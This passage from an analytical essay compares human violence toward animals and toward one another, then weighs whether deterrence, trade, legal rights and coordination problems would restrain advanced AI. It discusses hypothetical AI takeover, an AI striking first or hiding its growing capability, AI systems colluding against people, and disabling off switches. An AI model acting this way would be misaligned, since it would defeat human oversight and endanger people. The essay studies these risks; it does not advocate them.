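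Conservation is one reason for the decline. Another is that the most vulnerable island species died out soon after people arrived, leaving the tougher ones. But some of the decline may not be real, because the IUCN lists extinctions late. Cooke and colleagues also found a small decline in bird extinctions since 1939, and warn that later discoveries could turn it into an increase. They cite forecasts that another 226 to 738 bird species will die out over the next few hundred years.

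Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who argue that a sixth mass extinction is under way, told CNN that species are disappearing much faster than at any other time in the last million years. This could be true even if extinctions peaked around 1900, because the rate could have fallen since then and still be far above the natural one. The peak is good evidence that extinctions are not accelerating, but weak evidence that wildlife is safe, because the number of animals can keep falling while extinctions slow, as Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) points out.

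The clearest example is the decline of wild mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that they weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Lior Greenspoon led the study, while people and domestic mammals weigh about 1.1 billion. The wild share of total mammal mass has dropped from about half to about 5%.

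Wild animals are difficult to count, so these totals are less certain than they look. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate that just 158 species weigh 55 million tonnes. In *Reply to Santini et al.* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues object that this method gives populations far larger than experts believe exist. Estimates for the time before people spread across the world are even less certain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues. But livestock outweigh wild mammals by so much that none of these disputes would reverse the comparison.

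People also hunt differently from other predators. For *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (2015), Chris Darimont and colleagues collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that hunters, fishers or wild predators kill each year. People killed adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators, and took land carnivores and fish especially heavily. Wolves and sharks often take the young, which a population can replace fairly quickly, while killing adults removes animals that would have bred.

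*Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) reports that people hunt, fish or collect some 15,000 of about 47,000 vertebrate species, including many for the pet trade and for medicine. Over an area of the same size, people exploit up to 300 times as many species as a comparable predator does. This compares the number of species exploited, not the number of animals killed.

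### Murder, war and killing by states

The most reliable figures on the harm people do to one another are for homicide. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that about 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000. UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* gives rates of 15 in the Americas, 12.7 in Africa and 2.2 in Europe. The website HumanProgress reproduces a more recent United Nations figure for the world, 5.1 in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015.

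Deaths from organised violence, by contrast, have risen. About 244,600 people were killed in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026), up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 of the deaths. Another 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians by governments or organised groups. That was more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of the massacres in and around El Fasher in Sudan.

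The Uppsala researchers publish low, best and high estimates for each conflict, as Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* (2026) explains. They count only deaths from the violence itself, so the total leaves out people who starve or die of disease because of a war. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths come to 3 per 100,000. Adding the latest homicide rate brings this to about 8 a year.

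This is a low figure by the standards of the twentieth century. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987, with the largest shares in the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany. His total implies roughly 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Other scholars think it is much too high, because he relied on secondary sources of very uneven quality. But even half that rate would be about four times the present death rate from homicide and organised violence combined.

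Any such total also depends on what counts as killing. Rummel at first left out the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. He later decided that Mao's government had knowingly let people starve, and added 38 million deaths, more than the number of soldiers who died in the two world wars combined.

Steinhardt avoids some of these problems by counting disasters of every kind. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He didn't use a separate list for genocides because most of those deaths were already in the war totals. He found 17 events in recorded history that each killed at least 1% of humanity in under ten years. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics.

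Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt also found that, above this threshold, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to severity. The yearly chance of an event that kills at least a share *r* of humanity is therefore about 2% × (1% ÷ *r*). For an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, that is 0.2%, or about one every five centuries. The 0.2% figure is less reliable than the 2% figure because it depends on a curve fitted to only a few cases.

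If each of these eleven rare events killed just 1% of humanity, together they would average 21 deaths per 100,000 people a year since 1500, more than twice the current rate for homicide and organised violence. People are not to blame for all of these deaths, since epidemics can start naturally, but Steinhardt notes that war and bad government made many famines and epidemics worse. He also suspects that major wars have been rare since the 1950s because of American power, and that this calm may be ending.

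### Killing within mammal species

Whether people are unusually violent depends on how often other animals kill their own kind. In *The Phylogenetic Roots of Human Lethal Violence*, José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) measured violence as the percentage of all deaths caused by members of the same species. They compared records of more than four million deaths from 1,024 mammal species with data from about 600 human populations, from the Stone Age to the present.

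The researchers then used the mammal family tree to predict the share of human deaths caused by other people. Closely related species tend to have similar levels of violence, so the levels among our relatives suggest what to expect of us. The prediction was about 2%. The figure for mammals in general is about 0.3%, but it was probably already close to 2% for the ancestors of the primates and of the apes, so violence of this kind seems to be much older than humanity.

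The evidence from prehistoric bands and tribes was close to the prediction. Later societies varied much more. Many were far more violent, while modern states have mostly been less violent. The figures above give a similar result for today, with homicide and organised violence causing about 660,000 of the world's roughly 62 million deaths each year, or about 1%.

The comparison puts a lion that kills a rival's cubs in the same category as a soldier who kills another soldier, though infanticide and war have little in common. Skeletons are imperfect evidence, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and archaeologists are more likely to notice a mass grave than scattered peaceful burials. The finding that violence varied so much between societies is more secure than the exact figure of 2%. That variation suggests institutions make a large difference, since human biology has changed little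 in that time.

### Human groups at very unequal power

Worldwide averages are a poor guide to what happens when one group has far more power than another. Some of the worst episodes in human history happened when such unequal groups met, and these episodes resemble people's treatment of animals more closely than murder or ordinary war does.

The earliest case, the disappearance of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago, is the hardest to interpret. They had shared Europe with modern humans for several thousand years. Our ancestors may have killed them or taken the best hunting grounds. The two groups certainly had children together, since most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. *Inbreeding, Allee Effects and Stochasticity Might Be Sufficient to Account for Neanderthal Extinction* (Vaesen et al., 2019) simulated small populations and found that bad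 luck and the difficulty of finding mates could have ended the Neanderthals without any competition from modern humans. A more capable group may have replaced them, but this isn't established.

The collapse of the peoples of the Americas after 1492 is far better documented. *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Alexander Koch and colleagues, 2019) combines regional estimates and concludes that about 60 million people lived there before contact and that some 56 million had died by 1600. This was about 90% of the population of the Americas and about a tenth of humanity. The figures are very uncertain because there was no census in 1492.

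Most of these deaths came from disease rather than war, as Steinhardt notes. Europeans brought smallpox and measles to people with no immunity, and for the most part they neither planned nor understood the epidemics, so it would be wrong to count all 56 million deaths as human violence. But some of them should count, because conquerors forced survivors to work in mines and on plantations, took their land and broke up their communities, so more of the sick died and fewer children were born. Historians can't say exactly how many people died of each cause, because the same person might have been hungry, overworked and ill.

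Other collapses didn't depend on epidemics. From 1904, German troops in what is now Namibia drove the Herero people into the desert, kept them from the waterholes and put survivors in camps. Historians estimate that up to four-fifths of the Herero died, along with about half of the neighbouring Nama. On the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, two Māori tribes with guns invaded in 1835 and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had a long-standing law against killing. By 1862 only 101 of well over 1,500 Moriori remained. The Moriori and the Māori had common ancestors only a few centuries earlier, so a collapse like this doesn't require a large difference in ability between the two groups.

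Genocides within a society have killed comparable shares of a people. Nazi Germany and its allies murdered about six million Jews, around two-thirds of those in Europe. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, including probably three-quarters of the Tutsi. The killers were no more intelligent than their victims, but they controlled the state, and the victims had little means of defence.

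Some of the people responsible for such losses spoke of them as natural events. Cardini quotes General James Carleton, who commanded US campaigns against the Apache and the Navajo, and whose soldiers had forced thousands of Navajo from their homes. Carleton compared Native Americans to the mammoths and giant sloths, and said that they too were "passing away". Cardini stresses how uncertain the cause of the Ice Age extinctions is, but argues that even if people played a decisive part, later destruction would not be inevitable, because culture can change far faster than genes.

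### The two records in three measures

One can compare the records by yearly deaths, by the share of a population lost in the worst episodes, and by the number of species or human groups that people have wiped out.

| Measure | People and other species | People and one another |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 | Few or none from hunting in many wild species; about 20,000 in cattle | About 8 today; several times more over much of the twentieth century |
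| Share lost in the worst episodes | 100% of each extinct species; over 99.9% of American bison | About a tenth of humanity; two-thirds or more of some peoples |
| Species or groups ended | 989 recorded species since 1500; an estimated 1,430 bird species in 126,000 years | No human species since the Neanderthals, whose end may have had other causes; some distinct peoples |

Whether people kill other animals at a higher rate than they kill one another depends on the species. Farmers slaughter around 300 million of the world's 1.5 billion cattle each year, a rate about 2,500 times the rate at which people kill one another. But Darimont and colleagues found that people use only a third of vertebrate species. Animals of many other species are probably less likely than humans to be killed by a person, at least excluding deaths from habitat destruction.

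A yearly death rate is also a poor guide to whether a population will survive. Cattle die at a very high rate but are in no danger of extinction, because farmers breed replacements. Nobody bred replacements for mammoths. If hunting made deaths exceed births by just 0.5% a year, a population of a million animals would fall to a single animal in about 2,800 years, though the loss would be hard to notice within one hunter's lifetime. The human population still grows by about 0.85% a year, or 850 per 100,000. Killing would have to increase roughly a hundredfold to cancel out that growth.

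In the worst episodes, other species have lost a larger share of their numbers than humanity as a whole ever has. People reduced the American bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand during the nineteenth century, while no event in recorded history has come close to killing most of humanity. But people have been about as dangerous to peoples without the means to defend themselves as they have been to wild animals. Wild mammals have declined by 70% since 1850, and the Herero, the Moriori and many peoples of the Americas lost a larger share of their populations than that.

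The gap is widest on the third measure. People have driven at least hundreds of other species extinct, and probably well over a thousand, but not their own. Human survival is only limited reassurance, since nobody would be left to record human extinction. Most species that came under human power have also survived, as the extinction figure of 0.6% since 1500 illustrates. Those that died out were disproportionately large or confined to islands, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for any particular species.

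Lost peoples are harder to count than lost species, because a people can come to an end while its descendants live on. Some descendants of the Moriori are reviving their language and customs, but nobody can bring back the moa, the giant flightless birds that died out after people settled New Zealand. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths could reasonably see the twentieth century as the worst part of either record. There is more reason to choose the extinctions if irreversible losses matter most, even though some extinctions took thousands of years and involved very little killing in any one year.

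## What restrains people, and whether it would restrain AI

Even with all their wars and massacres, people kill one another far less often than they could. Almost any adult could kill a neighbour with a kitchen knife, but hardly anyone does. People hold back because others are about as strong as they are, because they fear retaliation, because they gain from trade, because of the law, and because most of them don't want to kill. Their loyalties are also too divided for one large group to turn on everyone else at once. Anyone reassured by humanity's survival of its own violence is relying on these restraints, so it matters whether they would also work on AI systems far more capable than people.

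### Equality, retaliation and fellow feeling

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are nearly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. The strongest person is still vulnerable while asleep, and nobody can become safe through strength alone, so even strong people have a reason to want peace.

This equality depends on each person having only one body, which several others together can overpower. An AI could run as many copies in different data centres, so destroying one would leave the rest intact. People acting together might still match such a system, but only while it depended on them for chips and electricity.

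Deterrence can work even between unequal sides. A small country with a few nuclear weapons can deter a large one if it could still strike back after an attack and the attacker has something to lose. Deterrence can also restrain individuals. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests.

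Prison would mean little to an AI, but an AI could lose money, computing power or its existence. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a misaligned AI may expect to lose all of these anyway, because its owner can legally delete or retrain it at any time. A threat of punishment then adds nothing. To deter an AI, people also need a way to strike back. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an off switch that worked only some of the time would give an AI more to lose by attacking. They suggest that a system for crippling the production of advanced chips in an emergency would do the same, and it might hurt AI much more than people. But neither would deter an AI that could disable it first.

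Most people refrain from murder because they have no wish to kill, not because they have weighed the penalty. Their concern for others has roots in evolution and upbringing, and it tends to be strongest towards family and weaker towards strangers. It is weaker still towards other species. Salib and Goldstein note that consumers will pay little to prevent the suffering of farm animals. AI systems have no evolved attachment to anyone, though they learn from human writing and their developers try to teach them concern for people.

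Unlike the other restraints, fellow feeling doesn't depend on the balance of power. Parents look after babies who can neither hurt them nor pay them. If AI systems reliably cared about people, their superior strength would matter much less. But such a system would not be seriously misaligned, so anyone who counts on this restraint is assuming that developers will solve alignment, and whether they will is in dispute.

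### The bargaining model of war

Groups that dislike one another usually keep the peace, even when they are strong enough to fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains this with the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, war destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would.

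Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a stake of 1, which stands for everything they both want. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stake. Humans would win with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting, whoever wins. Humans can therefore expect *p* − *c* from fighting, and the AI can expect (1 − *p*) − *c*. Humans prefer peace if their share is greater than *p* − *c*. The AI prefers peace if the human share is less than *p* + *c*, because it then keeps more than it could expect from fighting.

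If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1, any human share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war. For example, a share of 0.6 gives humans 0.6 instead of 0.5 and the AI 0.4 instead of 0.3. The range of possible deals is 2*c* wide, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

The model doesn't require either side to be kind. Anyone who thinks an AI whose goals conflict with ours would inevitably attack therefore has to explain why it wouldn't take a deal that was better for it than fighting.

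One explanation is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If humans think their chance of winning is 0.9, they will refuse any share below 0.8. If the AI thinks the human chance is only 0.4, it will offer them no more than 0.5. At least one side is wrong, but no deal can satisfy both.

The other explanation is a commitment problem, a situation in which two sides would gain from a deal but can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose the AI is improving, so the human chance of victory is 0.6 now but will be 0.2 from the next period on. Suppose also that the outcome of a war is permanent, so fighting now is worth 0.5 to humans in every period. If they wait, the AI will concede at most 0.3 (0.2 + 0.1) in each later period.

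Over *n* periods, humans can expect 0.5*n* from fighting immediately. Peace gives them at most 1 + 0.3(*n* − 1), even if the AI concedes the entire stake in the first period. Peace is slightly better for them over three periods (1.6 compared with 1.5), but war is better over four (2.0 compared with 1.9), and its advantage grows with every further period.

Both sides would do better with some deals than with this war. If the AI left humans 0.55 in every period, they would get more than the 0.5 they could expect from fighting, and the AI would get 0.45 instead of 0.3. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 0.7 a period from fighting and would have no reason to accept 0.45. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack while they are still ahead. The AI can foresee that they might attack, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving.

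In this example, a preventive attack makes sense only if the human chance of victory falls by more than 2*c*, or 0.2. If it fell only from 0.6 to 0.5, humans could still hope for up to 0.6 a period later, and attacking would gain them nothing.

### Applying the model to AI and humanity

Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He concludes that war between such systems and humanity would be unusually likely, because both explanations for war apply especially strongly in this case.

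It would be very hard to estimate who would win a war between humans and AI. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and chemical or biological weapons might not affect software. Human enemies can often learn from their earlier wars, but humans and AI have never fought one. Uncertainty alone wouldn't stop the two sides from agreeing on the odds, but Goldstein doubts that they would agree, because AI systems may analyse evidence differently and each side has an incentive to bluff. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile, which would make them certain of winning and leave them seeing no need to bargain.

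The commitment problem could be even worse. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may speed up their own development. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, because the rising side can compensate the other as its power grows. A sudden shift leaves less time for this. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared what Iraq could do once it had nuclear weapons.

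Some likely disputes would also be about power itself. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people who agreed to let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, which are hard to divide because the high ground gives whoever holds it a military advantage.

To address shifting power, he proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which in the model would keep *p* from falling. But the cap raises another commitment problem, because rival companies and countries would all have to observe it, and each would fear that the others were secretly breaking it.

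Goldstein also considers how bad such a war might become. Human enemies often limit their wars by observing lines that both sides can recognise, such as a border, a coast or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to protect, so that each can answer a violation in kind. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems something comparable to protect, for instance a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which might match each human city with a cluster of computers that the AI would forfeit if it destroyed that city.

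Goldstein's conclusion depends on AI and humanity being fairly evenly matched. He doesn't apply the model to vastly stronger AI, because the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink as its advantage grows. The most the AI would concede is humans' chance of winning, *p*, plus its own losses from fighting as a share of the stake. If humans have a 1% chance of winning and the AI would lose only 1% of the stake by fighting, humans can get no more than 2%.

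People could still live comfortably on a small share of the economy. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 2% of it would be twenty times the size of today's entire economy. But humans would keep that share only because taking it was slightly more trouble than it was worth, and a further improvement in AI could make it worth taking.

### Trade and legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein want to change the incentives through law. They start from current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a system with the wrong goals, and the police and courts would support the company. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and to disable anyone who might help the company.

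They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and bring tort claims (lawsuits for compensation from someone who has harmed them), all of which companies already have. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein think that promising not to delete AI systems without good cause would fail, because the promise would burden people and AI systems would expect them to withdraw it later.

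The two sides couldn't just sign a contract not to fight, because if one broke it and won, no court would be left where the other could sue. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small contracts that courts can enforce. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would be worth. An attack would end the trade, so both sides would have a reason to keep the peace.

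This sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains counted for less, peace would generally only require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, no number of exchanges can bring the total above 3,000, so an attack remains more attractive. A 0.1% chance that trade will end after each exchange has the same effect. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the proposal works only if AI systems are patient and confident that people will go on trading with them.

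Trade doesn't always make war irrational, either. Even with these rights, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous, because giving something up at that point would be a believable sign that people intend to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today in those with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases both sides were human, so each could offer work that the other valued.

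Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell once AI was better than they were at everything, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but this would cost her $500 in lost fees. She pays an accountant $300 to do them, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power for something it valued more.

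Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, people are useful because they don't need chips to live, but if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Even when people's work is valuable, a stronger party may prefer to take it by force. Slave owners valued the labour of the people they enslaved, and the trade in cotton and sugar made slavery more profitable. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from an exchange, but the stronger side may still choose coercion, and people may not earn enough to live on.

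The rights could also make matters worse. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to grow until people could neither harm nor benefit it. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also require AI systems to disclose how they use their computing resources, and would set severe penalties for gaining power illegally. Yet Goldstein thinks a ban on self-improvement would be among the hardest terms for the two sides to agree on.

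Salib and Goldstein still expect the rights to reduce the danger on balance, because in their model conflict is practically certain without those rights. That near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. If a company could safely shut down a misaligned system, or if the system had little interest in power, giving it a bank account would add danger where there had been little. The proposal is most persuasive for AI that people can no longer control but that still depends on them.

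### Whether AI systems would unite

These models treat "humans" and "AIs" as two players, but people have never acted as a single player. A would-be conqueror needs soldiers and officials, who belong to families, faiths and countries with interests of their own. A plan to rob or kill everyone outside one group usually fails because too many people would have to agree to it. If AI systems were as divided as people are, humans might not have to face them all at once.

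In a 2024 addition to his running thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, the AI researcher Barnett (2020) doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might be much more intelligent than everyone else but would probably work within existing institutions rather than overthrow them.

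Hanson similarly argues that people should worry less about whether AI systems share their values than about whether both live under the same laws. Someone choosing a country to retire to doesn't need its inhabitants to share their tastes, but does need them to respect the property of people who no longer have much work to offer.

AI systems might have their own reasons to respect human property. They would need rules to settle disputes among themselves, and robbing one group could make every other group feel less safe. Most societies could easily seize the savings of everyone over 80 but don't, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. AI systems may also become obsolete, so they could benefit from a rule that protects those who can no longer compete.

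Barnett's comparison with engineered people leaves out much of what would restrain such people. They would grow up in human families, have one vulnerable body each, and probably have friends and relatives among ordinary people. AI systems could lack all of this. Many of them may also be copies of one model with the same goals. Salib and Goldstein think such copies are best treated as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate.

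AI systems with different goals could also collude. If together they could take everything people own, they could divide it among themselves. Goldstein describes how they might learn to cooperate, first by striking against the companies that employ them, then by pooling money, voting online and paying for their own police. They could be dangerous without a government, since loosely organised rebels can fight a civil war.

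Coordination is hard even for a group that would win if it acted together. Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. To make coordination harder for AI systems, Goldstein suggests building them with a wide range of designs, so that they think in different ways, and tying each one to an existing country. But AI systems may be able to inspect one another's code before making a deal, which would make it easier for them to conspire.

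The fear of being next may not protect people either. It protects them only if an attack on human property looks like a threat to all property. The difference between humans and AI is the kind of obvious line Schelling described, so AI systems could agree to rob people but not one another. In 1884 and 1885, rival European powers met in Berlin to settle rules for claiming territory in Africa, and they respected one another's claims far more than those of the people who lived there.

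Law can restrain powerful people because police and soldiers would act against them or refuse to carry out their orders. If AI systems ran the police, armies and factories, they would decide whether to enforce the law against themselves. They might keep the laws that were useful to them and drop those that protected people. Similarly, courts in the American South reliably enforced contracts between slave owners while the law treated the people being sold as property.

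Barnett had rejected the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI feigns good behaviour until it can take power. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Barnett, agreed that this was not so likely on a global scale but thought it plausible enough to guard against. Barnett's argument gives good reason to doubt that AI systems will revolt together as soon as they have goals of their own, but it is much less reassuring about a later period, when they no longer need people and hold most of the world's hard power.

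### Corporations as a test case

Grace tests the standard argument for existential risk from AI by replacing "AI" with "corporation". The argument then seems to imply that corporations will destroy humanity or take control of its future, but few people expect this. Grace concludes that the case against AI must depend on some difference between AI and corporations.

Carlsmith points out that people restrain the organisations they belong to. Grace considers two other possible differences between corporations and AI: corporations may not be intelligent enough to take over, and they may not pursue their goals consistently enough. Both limits could apply less to AI as it improves. A company's departments often work against one another, and its managers want promotions and holidays as well as profits. An AI might have fewer such conflicts, although Grace doubts that AI systems will necessarily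 pursue a single goal with total consistency.

Grace also questions whether most goals make taking over the world worthwhile. She would like a good romance, for example, and world domination might in theory help, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. A company that wants to sell more shoes is in much the same position. For AI to be different, a takeover would have to be so much easier that it went from a laughable plan to the best one available. Grace treats this as an open question. The answer depends heavily on the other obstacles to a takeover, including every restraint discussed above.

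Corporations have done great harm. Tobacco kills around seven million people a year, roughly ten times as many as homicide and organised violence together, and tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking is harmful. But corporations need living customers, and they have to obey governments that can tax them, restrict their advertising or close them down.

The English East India Company probably came closer than any other company to escaping such limits. It began as a group of London merchants in 1600 and eventually ruled much of India with a private army of about 200,000 men. In 1769 and 1770, a famine killed a large part of the population of Bengal while the company kept collecting taxes there. Its directors did this because they wanted revenue, not because they hated the people of Bengal, and the people who were starving had no power over them.

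Parliament gradually brought the East India Company under control, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, after a large part of the company's Indian army had rebelled. The company's power had depended on soldiers who could mutiny and on a state that could revoke its charter. A company that used AI in place of its soldiers and clerks would no longer be restrained by the threat of mutiny, and the state could restrain it only while the state was the stronger of the two.

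## Whether AI's values would be worse than those of future people or human rulers

If AI systems became too strong for people to restrain, the future would depend mostly on what those systems valued. How alarming that is depends partly on who would otherwise be in charge. Without AI, later generations of people would be in charge, and their values may be very different from ours. If AI simply obeyed orders, one person might use it to seize power. The AI systems' values could be better than that ruler's but worse than those of later generations, or the reverse.

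### Hanson on value drift

In 2023, Hanson argued that our descendants would be "unaligned" even if nobody built AI. Human culture is very plastic, so people with much the same genes have lived by very different values. He added that over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expected that pace to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. Our descendants would then soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours.

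At fifty times today's pace, thirty years would bring as much change as 1,500 years would now. Hanson therefore thinks these descendants may well arrive in our lifetimes, and that they would be more powerful than we are.

There is good historical evidence for the claim about plasticity. Slavery was legal across most of the world 300 years ago, and today hardly anyone defends it. The evidence for a fiftyfold acceleration is much weaker, and it is hard to see what could speed up the economy that much except AI or something like it. If AI caused most of the acceleration, the resulting value drift would be partly an effect of AI, and so a poor baseline for judging it.

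Hanson also expects AI to be less strange than people fear. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay that Panickssery (2023) excerpted, he calls AIs our "mind children". He expects their makers and customers to more or less choose their values, because both can see those values in everyday behaviour and test them in unusual situations.

Most people who answered Hanson's Twitter poll feared a single AI that finds a way to improve itself far faster than before, changes its goals radically and takes over. Hanson puts the chance of this at much less than 1%, because the advance would have to be sudden, improve many abilities and stay secret within one project for a long time, and each of these is rare. One reader replied that an AI able to improve itself would tend to make advances that are both sudden and broad, so treating the two as independent makes the scenario look less likely than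 it is.

### Carlsmith's replies

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument that AIs are no more likely than future humans to attack people or make the future worthless. Hanson concludes that fearing AIs more than future humans is a prejudice in favour of one's own group, which he calls "othering" the AIs.

Carlsmith points out that some fear of difference is reasonable. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you have good reason to worry when Bob gains power. The people most worried about AI also don't generally object to minds made of silicon, and many would care about the welfare of an AI that could suffer. The accusation of prejudice therefore depends on whether Hanson is right about how AIs and future humans would behave.

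Hanson argues that AIs will have values like ours because companies will train them to fit human jobs. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too quick. A spy can do good work as an embassy clerk for years without any loyalty to the embassy. Customers would soon notice if an AI were rude or incompetent, but they would learn much less about what it would do with power it had never had. Carlsmith also doubts that the law would go on protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power.

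He accepts Hanson's forecast about future humans for the sake of argument. Suppose human values would drift until our descendants made a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought. That would give anyone who wants the future to have value a reason to take more care over the values of future people, but it wouldn't be a reason to take less care over AI.

Hanson answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make our values more Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test because almost anyone is glad of whatever process produced their own values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't made our values more Greek. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would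 have been a mistake by his own standards.

But Hanson attributes past changes in values to competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and denies that reasoning had much to do with them. If he is right, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after hearing all our arguments, and if we are as relaxed about the future as he wants, we should expect our descendants to horrify us too. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.

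Hanson's stronger argument is that a society that vetoed each alarming future could end up vetoing progress altogether. He thinks that if people in the past had understood the changes that were coming, they would have voted against most of them, as the public in effect did with nuclear energy about fifty years ago. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort, but he answers that caring about future values doesn't require fixing today's values for ever, and that one can leave room for changes one would endorse on reflection. That aim is sensible, although nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes those are.

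Anyone who fears AI's values but not human value drift needs a reason for treating them differently, and the best one is probably biological. However much their cultures change, people still need food and company, and most love their children. Audiences still understand the grief in Greek plays written 2,400 years ago. An AI's values could drift without any of these biological limits. But genetic engineering could weaken the limits in people too, so they are less secure over the very long run.

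### Being killed and leaving a worthless future

Values usually change without bloodshed, and a generation that rejects its parents' values has very rarely tried to kill its parents. Attitudes to religion, sex and authority changed enormously in rich countries during the twentieth century, but the young kept paying for their parents' pensions. There are exceptions, as in Beijing in 1966, when students beat some of their teachers to death in the name of a new culture.

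Hanson argues that if his critics think AIs are far less aligned than human descendants, they must also think those descendants are far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them, even if culture changes faster than ever before. He asks how sure they are of this. He hopes that people left behind by such change could retire and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured if values change as much in a decade as they now would in a thousand years.

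Critics can reasonably be fairly sure of this, since love of one's parents has survived almost every change of values so far, but nobody has seen values change that fast. Value drift therefore gives someone who mainly wants their own family to survive the next fifty years little reason to worry less about AI. It matters more to someone who cares what people, or their successors, do over the next million years.

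Some people question whether human values deserve any priority over that longer period. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would give unaligned AIs a place in the legal system and some control of the future, just as he would give some control to human children who didn't share his exact values. He considers the preference for human values largely arbitrary from an impartial moral point of view. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that the opposite view often comes from the stereotype of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips.

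Barnett's comparison with children relies on his prediction that AIs will think much as we do. If they don't, he has much less reason to share the future with them. The comparison also does little to address the fear that AIs will kill people, since someone could accept AIs with different values and still object to being killed by them.

### A human who seizes power

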